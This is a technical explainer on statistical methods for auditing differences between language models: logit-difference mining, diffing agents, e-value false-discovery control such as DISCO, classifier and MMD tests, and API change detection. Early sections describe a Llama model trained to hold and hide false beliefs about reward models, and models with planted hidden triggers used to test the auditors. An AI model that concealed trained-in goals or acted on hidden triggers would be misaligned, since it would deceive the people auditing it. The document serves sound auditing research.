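Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained words about code, along with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents. A topic can therefore reflect the form of the training data as well as its subject.

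### Diff Mining against Activation Difference Lens

Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from an earlier paper by Minder and colleagues, averages the difference between two models' activations over a reference text and finds the tokens associated with that average. It can also add the difference back into the model to elicit what it learned. Unlike Diff Mining, ADL needs access to the models' internals.

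Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking. They mixed ordinary text into the training data, up to twice as much as the baking text, because narrow fine-tuning alone is unrealistically easy to detect. A language model that knew the training subject judged which tokens were relevant. An agent based on GPT-5 also questioned both models, with or without a token list, and a grader scored its guess about the training from 1 to 5. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture, and its lists led to better guesses. The comparison covers only one subject and one small model, so it does not establish that Diff Mining is better in general.

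A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A reward model scores another model's responses during training. One belief was that recipes score higher when they include chocolate. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to roughly a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the most boosted tokens in 12.5% of contexts, and the programming language "Kotlin" in 14.9%.

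That share overstates how much the tokens reveal, because the researchers matched them to a known list of beliefs. "Kotlin" fits the belief that reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code, but nobody could work out that belief from the token alone. "Math" counts as a match for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics is difficult. Matching the same tokens to 52 unrelated beliefs would show how many matches arise by chance.

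The choice of text matters here, just as the choice of prompt bank does elsewhere. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which fit a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds" and "probability", which fit another belief.

Diff Mining searches for differences but does not test them. If two models were identical, every logit difference would be zero apart from rounding error, so larger differences leave little doubt that the models differ. But the ranked token list only suggests what to investigate, because it does not show how the model's behaviour has changed. "Chocolate" on the list could mean that the model adds chocolate to recipes, avoids it, or merely discusses it more.

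An analyst could commit to the first of these readings before giving both models 100 new recipe requests that do not mention chocolate. Suppose only the fine-tuned model includes chocolate on 14 requests, and only the base model does on 2. McNemar's exact test then gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002, and the estimated increase in answers with chocolate is 12 percentage points on requests of this kind.

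## What changes when an agent chooses the prompts and keeps searching?

A fixed prompt bank can miss a difference that appears only on unusual requests. Suppose a change affects only a kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts. A random bank of 1,000 prompts, the size that Kempf and colleagues used, contains no such request about 37% of the time and at most two about 92% of the time. An agent (a language model that works in several steps and can use tools) can write its own prompts. If one response looks odd, the agent can send 20 more requests of the same kind to see whether the pattern continues.

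The size of a difference found this way applies only to the kind of prompts the agent wrote, and it doesn't measure how often users would encounter the difference.

### Diffing agents

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built agents of this kind, which it calls diffing agents, and described them in an informal research update in 2026. Each investigation starts with a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent then has ten turns to send prompts to both models, and can get up to five responses from each model at a time. It sees only the models' final responses, not their reasoning. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical, look for evidence against this at the 5% significance level, and try to refute its own hypotheses. It must report what differs and when, or that it found no difference.

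The researchers ran 50 investigations for each pair of models, using 50 seed prompts written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all produced a finding, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair. One of these was that in short stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named the hero Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's sex and name. Another was that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added details of suicide helplines when it refused requests for help with violence or weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

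An ordinary prompt bank might contain no stories about brave professionals, so these findings show the advantage of letting the agent choose new prompts based on what it has already found. The researchers report that the findings held up in spot checks, but spot checks don't provide an error rate.

### Identical models and planted differences

The team also ran the agent on two copies of the same model, where any reported difference is false, and found that the false-positive rate was generally low. But fifty runs are too few to establish a very low rate. Even if the agent reported no difference in any of them, a true rate of nearly 6% would still be plausible.

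To create a test with known answers, the researchers combined seven triggers with three behaviours. For example, one model replied in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words. A program gave the model the hidden instruction to do this only when another language model confirmed that the trigger was present, so the two models should have behaved alike on all other prompts. A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half a point for the right behaviour. A narrower version of either earned a quarter point instead.

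In the French case, the agent earned full marks for reporting that the model answered in French when English prompts were shorter than about 175 characters. It did worse on the pair where a spelling error in the prompt triggered British spelling. None of the seed prompts contained a spelling error. In one report on that pair, the agent said only that one model would not identify itself as Gemini, and the report scored zero.

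The agents were generally better at identifying behaviours than triggers, although the researchers caution that this may be due to the triggers and behaviours they chose. A finding with the wrong trigger can be misleading. In another test, one model changed its usual indentation of Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indented with four spaces and the other with two, but did not mention animals. This report earned half a point, but it is false as a general statement about the two models. Running the agent on identical models would not reveal this kind of error.

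The indentation test was part of a comparison between diffing agents and agents that could question only the altered model. The other behaviours tested were responses about 10% longer than usual and a reversed choice between plain text and typeset mathematics. The diffing agents nearly always scored higher. In the indentation test, the single-model agent missed the change and reported that the model named nearly all cats and dogs "Barnaby". That may well be true, but without a second model for comparison, the agent couldn't tell whether the model already did this before it was altered.

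The agent chose its own prompts for the Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman, but it still missed the assumption. It found side effects of the training instead, as did the methods that Kempf and colleagues tried.

### Why the simple split is no longer enough

Each diffing agent proposes and validates its hypothesis in a single investigation, so the responses that suggested a difference can also count as evidence for it. Suppose two identical models each answer ten prompts five times, and every feature an agent might notice has a 50% chance of appearing in each response. On any one prompt, a given feature has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing in all five responses from one model and none from the other. An agent that could notice 200 features would have 2,000 chances to see such a split, and would see about four on average.

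The researchers expect that using separate agents to propose and validate hypotheses would substantially reduce false positives. Separating the agents restores the usual split between exploratory and held-out data. That split is enough if the search ends before testing begins, but two problems remain if the agent keeps searching after it sees test results.

An agent that keeps searching creates two statistical problems. The first is that it may test the same hypothesis repeatedly as data arrives. Testing a false hypothesis at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false-positive rate of about 14%. With ten batches the rate is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of batches a false hypothesis will eventually pass. The second problem is that nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses the agent will test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method requires that number, but if the agent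 adds hypotheses until one passes, the number depends on the results.

### Evidence that can accumulate

E-values address the first problem. An e-value is a non-negative number E, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the result of a bet. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, there were 22 on which exactly one release used a table. If the releases are equally likely to use tables, each of the 22 is like a fair coin toss. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes half of her money on the new release every time, so a win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. On average, she neither gains nor loses. After 17 wins and 5 losses she has

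1.5¹⁷ × 0.5⁵ ≈ $31.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that her money reaches $20 is at most 1/20, however long she plays. She can therefore check the total after every prompt, stop as soon as it reaches $20, and still have a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

A formula called a calibrator converts any valid p-value into an e-value:

E = κ p^(κ−1),

where the analyst chooses κ between 0 and 1 in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of E is exactly 1. A smaller κ is a more aggressive bet, with larger gains from strong evidence and larger losses from weak evidence.

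| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50.2 |

Converting a p-value to an e-value can lose evidence. The one-sided p-value for the split of 17 to 5 is about 0.0085, which becomes an e-value of only 5.4 with κ = 0.5. The direct bet gave an e-value of 31, although its stake happened to suit the data.

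The agent can multiply e-values from fresh batches of responses. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives E = 5, and if a second batch also gives 0.01, the product is 25. The agent can look at the first batch before deciding whether to collect a second, because the expected value of each new factor is still at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Multiplying p-values does not give a valid p-value. The product of two p-values of 0.01 is 0.0001, but under the null hypothesis a product that small occurs about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as a valid p-value that small would.

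### Choosing among many e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-values and called the result e-BH, or eBH. For K hypotheses and a target FDR of α, the analyst ranks the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest rank k for which

E₍ₖ₎ ≥ K / (kα),

and accepts the top k hypotheses.

With ten hypotheses and α = 0.1, a single discovery requires an e-value of 10/0.1 = 100. Two batches, each with a p-value of 0.01, give a combined e-value of only 25, but a third such batch would raise it to 125, which is enough. Four hypotheses with e-values of 25 would also all pass, because the threshold for four discoveries is 10/(4 × 0.1) = 25.

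To prove this bound, suppose the method accepts R hypotheses. Each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false hypothesis accepted adds 1/R to the share of false findings, so that share is at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the false hypotheses. There are at most K false hypotheses, each with an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false findings is at most α.

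This proof does not require the e-values to be independent, which matters because an agent's hypotheses often overlap. By contrast, strong dependence can raise the FDR of the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method by a factor of up to about log K, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025).

The drawback is lower power. With κ = 0.5, reaching an e-value of 100 in a single batch requires a p-value of 0.000025, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method would count a lone p-value of 0.01 among the same ten hypotheses as a discovery. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that eBH's actual FDR is often far below its target, which leaves true differences undetected.

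Wang and Ramdas's boosted eBH recovers some of this power when we know how the e-values behave under the null hypothesis. In the example with ten hypotheses, the two highest cut-offs are 100 and 50, so rounding an e-value of 70 down to 50 doesn't change the result. Boosted eBH therefore multiplies each e-value by a constant, chosen so that its average under the null, after rounding down, is still at most 1.

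### Testing what an agent reports

Madras and colleagues measured how often searching agents are wrong and how much eBH helps. They compared five ways of using a language model to find patterns in a target model, none of which ran a statistical test. The simplest asked the target to describe its own behaviour, and two others spread queries over a fixed list of categories. The last two chose new queries based on earlier responses. One of these, the investigator agent, kept a log of everything it had seen, which makes it the closest of the five to a diffing agent.

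Two of the tasks concerned text. One was to find dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and the second was to find topics on which it doesn't hedge. The other three tasks concerned images. The goal was to find out when a model draws orange cats, when it draws right-handed people, and when it can complete a symmetrical pattern.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so the researchers estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) from the retests, which used 100 new queries for each pattern. A false pattern should have a retest p-value above 0.5 about half of the time, and a true pattern should rarely have one that high. The estimated FDR was therefore twice the share of patterns with a p-value above 0.5.

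Madras and colleagues give the range of false discovery rates (FDRs) across methods as 40% to 95%, but the averages over all tasks in their tables run from about 40% for the investigator agent to about 80% for self-description. Self-description did worst on the text tasks, with an FDR of 93%. In one image test, a model's description of its own weaknesses led to the hypothesis that it would complete complex patterns correctly less than 90% of the time, but it succeeded on 99 of the 100 new queries.

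The separate test described earlier is an eBH wrapper that can run after any of the five methods. It brought the average FDR down to around the 10% target but lost 36% of the true findings. Once the search ends, the wrapper divides the reserved half of the queries equally among the reported hypotheses and converts each p-value to an e-value for boosted eBH.

The target was not met on the handedness task, where the estimated FDR with eBH was 29% for self-description and about 20% for two other methods. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were too vague to test consistently. The guarantee applies to a hypothesis as measured in the first test, and a vague hypothesis may be interpreted differently in a retest.

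### DISCO

The wrapper gives each hypothesis the same number of new queries, even if the first few make the answer obvious. Madras and colleagues therefore designed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes), which alternates between searching and testing. It repeats these steps until the query budget runs out:

1. A language model, the selector, chooses an existing hypothesis or writes a new one. For a new hypothesis, the agent fixes the statistical test and its direction before generating any queries.
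2. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of queries for that hypothesis, without seeing earlier responses.
3. The target answers, and the test produces a p-value.
4. The calibrator converts the p-value to an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
5. If the total reaches an exit value, or the hypothesis has had its maximum number of batches, DISCO retires it from further testing.

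When the search ends, DISCO applies eBH to all the hypotheses, setting K to the number actually tested, whereas standard eBH needs a fixed K. In the recipe task, a budget of 900 queries in batches of 30 allowed up to 30 hypotheses. With K fixed at 30, a lone discovery at α = 0.1 would need an e-value of 300. If the agent tested only 15 hypotheses and used the other batches to retest them, setting K to 15 would halve that to 150.

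Setting K to the number of hypotheses actually tested is not safe, because the agent can influence that number. Suppose all of the hypotheses are false, and the agent stops at its first success. The first e-value is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the cut-off is 10, so the chance of a false finding is 10%. If the first e-value is 0, the agent tests a second hypothesis, whose e-value is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. With K = 2, the cut-off is 20, and the total chance of a false finding rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%. This exceeds α even though both e-values are valid, because the agent keeps K small whenever an early e-value is large.

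DISCO limits this influence by restricting what the selector sees. Its guarantee depends on four assumptions:

- The analyst fixes the exit value and the maximum number of batches in advance, and DISCO never reopens a retired hypothesis.
- The selector sees the hypotheses and, for each one, only the range its e-value falls in, such as "below 0.99" or "at least 50". It never sees the responses.
- The distribution of p-values for a false hypothesis is known. Adding a small random element to the test can make it uniform.
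- The target's response depends only on the current query, which holds for a fixed model without memory.

Let P_H be the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the exit value, E_A the largest average e-value of a false hypothesis that has not reached it, and K̄ the maximum number of hypotheses. Then

FDR ≤ α E_A + K̄ P_H.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.05, κ is 0.5, the exit value is 200, and there are at most 30 hypotheses with three batches each. E_A is about 1 and P_H is 0.00006, so the bound is 0.05 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and an exit value of 50, E_A falls to 0.75 but P_H rises to 0.0026, so the bound is about 12%. If the bound exceeds the target, the analyst can run eBH at a stricter level.

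The experiments with language and image models used a second guarantee, calculated after each run from the number of hypotheses tested. It keeps the expected share of false findings (the false discovery rate, or FDR) at or below 10%, provided that no false hypothesis reached the exit value of 50. The calculated probability that a false hypothesis did reach 50 averaged 4.1% on the text tasks and 2.3% on the image tasks. If every finding in those cases is counted as false, the overall FDR could be as high as about 14% on the text tasks and 12% on the image tasks.

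### How DISCO performed

The table gives average results per run for equal query budgets. "Verified" means the retest gave a p-value of 0.05 or less. The method in the third row uses the same kind of adaptive loop as DISCO but sets K to the maximum number of hypotheses. The method in the last row accepts any hypothesis as soon as its e-value reaches 10, with no correction for the number tested.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: verified | Text: FDR | Images: reported | Images: verified | Images: FDR |
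|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive loop, preset K | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |
| Accept when E reaches 10 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found more verified patterns than the investigator agent, even without eBH, and almost none of them appeared to be false. One verified pattern was that prompts for gentle or patient cats produced more orange cats than prompts for angry or hissing ones.

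DISCO's advantage varied widely between tasks. On handedness, it averaged 13.2 verified patterns against 2.9 for the investigator agent, which accounts for its entire lead on images. On symmetry, it averaged only 1.05 against the agent's 2.25. Madras and colleagues suggest this is because language models have less useful intuition about such an unusual task. The budget may also have mattered, since 400 queries in batches of 50 gave DISCO only eight batches. The counts don't show how many of the verified patterns overlap.

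Hiding the responses from the selector seems to have done little harm. The DISCO results average this version with one whose selector could see exact e-values and summaries of the responses. On the text tasks, the restricted selector led to 8.9 verified patterns per run, compared with 5.3 for the unrestricted one. On images, the two were nearly equal.

In the last row, accepting every hypothesis that reaches 10 worked about as well as DISCO, so DISCO's correction may not be necessary on these tasks. But in simulations where true behaviours were rare, the uncorrected rule exceeded its target FDR at every level tested, while DISCO stayed within it. Two nearly identical models would also have few true differences, so the correction could matter more for them.

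The language model that found the patterns also wrote the new queries for the retests and arranged the scoring, although in a fresh context and with instructions to try to disprove the hypothesis. An error it makes consistently, such as misjudging what counts as right-handed, could therefore pass both tests.

DISCO reports its findings only at the end. An analyst who wants a decision on each hypothesis as it arrives can instead use SAFFRON, an online method, which handles p-values one at a time without requiring their total number in advance. It starts with a limited allowance for false positives, uses part of it on tests, and regains some with each discovery. However, each decision is final, so an agent cannot return to a promising hypothesis with another batch, and SAFFRON's standard guarantee requires more independence between the p-values than eBH does.

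### Extending DISCO to two models

Madras and colleagues define their problem for a single target model, and none of their experiments tests for a difference between two models. Their agent can use McNemar's test and other two-group comparisons, but these compare different prompts to the same model, such as requests for a recipe in English and in French.

The setup can accommodate two models if we treat them as one target that returns a pair of responses to each prompt. Let A and B be the models, P_h the distribution of prompts that hypothesis h concerns, and f_h a frozen rule that gives 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise. To test whether A shows the feature more often, the null hypothesis would be

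H₀: Pr[f_h(x, A(x)) = 1] ≤ Pr[f_h(x, B(x)) = 1], with x drawn from P_h.

If both models are fixed and keep no memory between prompts, the pair meets DISCO's last assumption. A randomized version of McNemar's exact test can give each batch a p-value that is uniformly distributed when the two rates are equal.

This example uses invented numbers to show how evidence might accumulate for the hypothesis that Gemini 3 Flash names its brave heroes Elias Thorne more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Both models receive 30 new story requests, with professions drawn at random from a list. Only Gemini 3 Flash uses the name on ten of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is never the only one to use it. If we leave out the random element, the one-sided p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, and with κ = 0.5 the e-value is 16. A second batch with the same result raises the e-value to 256. If the agent has tested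 ten hypotheses, this one then passes at α = 0.1 even if no other does.

The test would confirm the behaviour on stories about brave professionals, but it would not show that the word "brave" matters. That claim should be tested separately, because the diffing agents were weaker at identifying triggers. The null hypothesis would be that the gap between the two models is no larger on these requests than on the same requests without "brave".

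## How do readable tests compare with opaque classifier tests?

An opaque test does not have to describe the difference it detects, so its statistic can use anything in the text, including combinations of many weak signals that no short sentence could describe. The most common approach is to train a classifier to guess which model wrote each response.

### Testing with a classifier

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps. For two releases of a language model, they are as follows:

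1. Collect equal numbers of responses from the two releases, and label the old ones 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle the responses and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part. For a response z, its output f(z) estimates the probability that the new release wrote it.
4. Use the classifier to label every held-out response, with 0.5 as the cut-off, and calculate its accuracy.
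5. Compare this accuracy with one half.

If the releases behave alike, each of the classifier's guesses on the held-out responses is a fair coin toss. With n held-out responses, its accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 1,000, the test rejects the null hypothesis at the one-sided 5% level if accuracy exceeds 52.6%. The classifier can be as complicated as the analyst likes because its training ends before the test begins, just as the search for a readable hypothesis ends before that hypothesis is frozen and tested.

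If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. Reaching 80% power takes about 90 held-out responses if the true accuracy is 63%, but about 15,500 if it is 51%. More training data can raise the accuracy but leaves fewer responses for the test.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried a small neural network on the conference papers that Jitkrittum and colleagues had compared using optimised test locations. The network detected the difference between every pair of fields in essentially every run, slightly more often than the optimised locations had, but it did not produce a list of words.

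The p-value can also come from shuffling the labels. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in an early version of *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two ways to do this. Shuffling only the held-out labels tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, while shuffling all the labels and retraining each time tests whether any classifier of that type can. They prefer retraining but expect the results to be similar, and retraining a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of compute.

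### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't require a classifier. It uses a kernel k, which measures the similarity of two responses, and compares similarity within each model with similarity between the models:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are independent responses from one model, and z and z′ are independent responses from the other, all to the same prompt. If the models behave alike, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

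Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Suppose one model writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the other writes "a dog sat" and "a cat sat". Each model's two responses match in two positions. The four pairs with one response from each model match in 1, 2, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 1, so the estimated MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. Shuffling the labels then gives a p-value.

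The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that only checks whether two responses are identical can detect any difference given enough data, but a small sample may contain no identical responses. One that only records whether an answer is correct misses any change that leaves accuracy the same. An analyst can also learn a kernel by training a neural network on half of the data to make the two samples as distinguishable as possible, then freezing the network and testing on the other half.

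Rauba and colleagues instead measure similarity between embeddings, so that their test responds to meaning. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" make the same recommendation, but a kernel that compares them position by position treats them as completely different because no word is in the same position in both. They also point out that failing to reject the null hypothesis shows only that their measure detected no shift in meaning, and that the full distributions may still differ.

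### How easily classifiers tell language models apart

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 responses from each model and tested them on another 1,000 from each. The chat models below date from 2024.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
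| Any two of these | 97.2% to 99.9% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen 2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B | 63.1% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, most probable token against random sampling | 59.6% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B at five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |

Classifiers trained on responses to one set of prompts also worked on responses to other sets. With four smaller models, the classifiers were between 88% and 99% accurate when the training and test prompts came from different collections.

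Sun and colleagues describe the results for different sampling methods as only marginally better than chance, which is a fair description of how well the classifier identifies a single response. As a two-sample test, however, 59.6% accuracy on 2,000 held-out responses would be more than eight standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance, which would be strong evidence that the two distributions differ.

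### Detecting silent changes to a service

Opaque tests are well suited to checking whether a provider still serves the same model, because detecting a change is useful even without a description of it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows why such checks are needed by citing infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025. The faults degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

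Gao and colleagues first measured their MMD test's power on known changes. They had each model continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, in five languages, for 50 tokens. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, or 250 per model, the test's median power was 77.4% for detecting quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely) and watermarking. Power was much lower when quantization only reduced the weights from 32 bits to 16. The test also detected a Llama model's fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

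Gao and colleagues audited commercial Llama services in 2024 for less than $1 per test. The MMD between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and Meta's original was 0.03, about the same as between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The MMD does not show what Perplexity had changed. After reading some of the responses, Gao and colleagues suggested that Perplexity's version was less varied, a readable hypothesis that they could have tested separately.

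Token probabilities reveal changes at a much lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the test repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and compares the averages from two dates with a permutation test.

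They tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, with ten samples per prompt from each version. In the table, AUC is the probability that the test statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
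| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the MMD test was reliable only when about half were removed. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, return log probabilities.

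The 2026 method, B3IT, uses only the output tokens and looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. If an update raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.02, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.5%, which would take thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. B3IT finds suitable prompts by sending each candidate three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. On most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The method then costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only output text.

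Log-probability tests are the most sensitive to small changes but the least informative. A developer can learn almost nothing about how the model now answers medical questions from a shift in the token that follows "x". New hardware can also cause such a shift, and the tests don't distinguish between causes.

An honest provider may also use its own temperature, default instructions or penalties for repeated words. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) therefore uses a null hypothesis that includes many legitimate ways of running the same model. The method measures how surprising each response is under the advertised model, fits one temperature to the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain very surprising. In the four main experiments, the test had 33% to 100% power when a cheaper model secretly answered 10% of 200 requests. No honest service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%.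 An adapted version of the MMD test had no power once its threshold allowed for the same legitimate variation.

The company that developed API-TAIL ran this comparison. API-TAIL also had no power at the 10% rate when the substitute was an earlier Qwen release on the company's own platform with default settings.

### The highest possible accuracy

Any rule for guessing which model wrote a response, readable or not, assigns some set A of prompts and responses to the new release and everything else to the old one. Let P(A) and Q(A) be the probabilities that the old and new releases produce something in A. If both releases contribute equally many responses, the rule's accuracy is

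½ [1 − P(A)] + ½ Q(A) = ½ + ½ [Q(A) − P(A)].

The largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance, TV, so no rule can be more accurate than 1/2 + TV/2. The best rule chooses the new release whenever the new release is more likely than the old one to give that response to that prompt.

A judge with a frozen hypothesis is also a classifier, so the same limit applies to it. For the two Gemini versions, the rule "if the response contains a table, choose the newer one" has an accuracy of 56.6%, because tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer version's. This implies a TV of at least 0.132. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished GPT-4o from Claude with 99.3% accuracy, so the TV between those models on the prompts tested is at least about 0.986. Low accuracy doesn't imply a low TV, because a better classifier might find differences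 that the first one missed.

Readable and opaque tests differ in which sets A they can search. A neural network can search more of them, which can bring it closer to the limit, but it doesn't necessarily need less data.

### How much data each kind of test needs

An analyst who already has the rule about tables and only needs to test it can either compare the rule's accuracy with one half, as in the classifier test, or compare the two models' table rates directly. The following totals, for both models together, give 80% power at the one-sided 5% level by the standard approximations.

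| Rates of the feature | Accuracy of the rule | Responses needed, testing accuracy | Responses needed, comparing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 60% | 150 | 150 |
| 0.7% and 13.9% | 56.6% | 350 | 95 |
| 0% and 3.4% | 51.7% | 5,350 | 355 |

For the tables, testing accuracy takes almost four times as many responses as testing the feature directly. The accuracy test treats each guess as a coin toss, with a variance of 1/4. On average, 7.3% of responses contain a table, so the variance of this feature is 0.073 × 0.927, or about 0.068. The rarer the feature, the more the accuracy test overstates the noise. The approximation slightly underestimates the number of responses needed for such rare features, and Fisher's exact test would need about 110 instead of 95.

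An analyst can avoid this loss by shuffling the held-out labels instead of using the coin-toss formula. For a rule based on a single yes-or-no feature, the shuffled test is the same as Fisher's exact test. The loss therefore comes from how the test measures chance variation, not from using a classifier.

Another loss occurs with continuous scores. Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, the published version of the 2016 work, study two normal distributions with slightly different means. With many features and equal sample sizes, the accuracy of a linear classifier has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, compared with the best possible test, so it needs about 1.8 times as much data. Using half of the data for training contributes a factor of 0.71, and reducing every score to right or wrong contributes a factor of 0.80. Readable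 tests also lose efficiency by splitting the data.

Keeping the classifier's scores avoids the second factor. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) bases its test on the ratio f(z) / (1 − f(z)), which, with equal sample sizes, estimates how many times more likely z is under one distribution than under the other. The test approximates the likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known. In simulations in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018), a test based on predicted probabilities had about the same power as the standard test for a difference in means, while accuracy tests had less. The method of Pope and colleagues has the same advantage because its judge gives scores from 0 to 100.

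Opaque tests need much less data than readable ones when a model has changed slightly in many ways. Suppose each of 100 independent features appears in 50% of the old release's responses and 55% of the new one's. Guessing the release from any one feature is right only 52.5% of the time, and confirming that the feature's rates differ would take about 2,500 responses. Guessing from how many of the 100 features are present is right about 69% of the time, and a test of that accuracy needs only about 40 held-out responses. The classifier would still need training data to learn to count the features.

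Kim and colleagues recommend a test designed for a particular difference when an analyst can specify one that matters in practice, especially if data are scarce. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and highly structured and nobody can say in advance what the difference might be. Language model responses usually fit the second case, but a readable search can propose a specific difference, which makes the first approach possible.

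### What each result means in practice

| | Opaque test | Readable test |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a rejection | The models' responses differ somehow on the prompt bank | The models differ in the stated way, as the judge measures it |
| Meaning of no rejection | This classifier or kernel found too little evidence of a difference | There is too little evidence for the stated difference, and others remain possible |
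| Sensitivity to trivial formatting | Formatting alone can produce a rejection without anyone knowing | Formatting can produce a finding, but a reader can recognise it and set it aside |
| Data needed for the test | Little when many faint differences add up, much when the only difference is rare | Little for a strong, simple difference, much for a faint one |
| Use in a decision | Prompts an investigation or a return to the old version | Identifies a behaviour to fix, accept or document |

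A negative result from either kind of test is easy to overstate. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on sets of mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled responses.

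Formatting matters because classifiers rely heavily on superficial clues. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could identify which model wrote a response with around 50% accuracy from the first token alone, where chance was 20% or 25%. Some models often begin with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". A classifier test could therefore reject only because the two models' opening words differ.

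### Explaining the classifier afterwards

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest reading the responses that the classifier labels most confidently and inspecting the features it relies on. Inspecting the features is easy if the classifier is a weighted sum of named features, but much harder if the classifier is a large language model.

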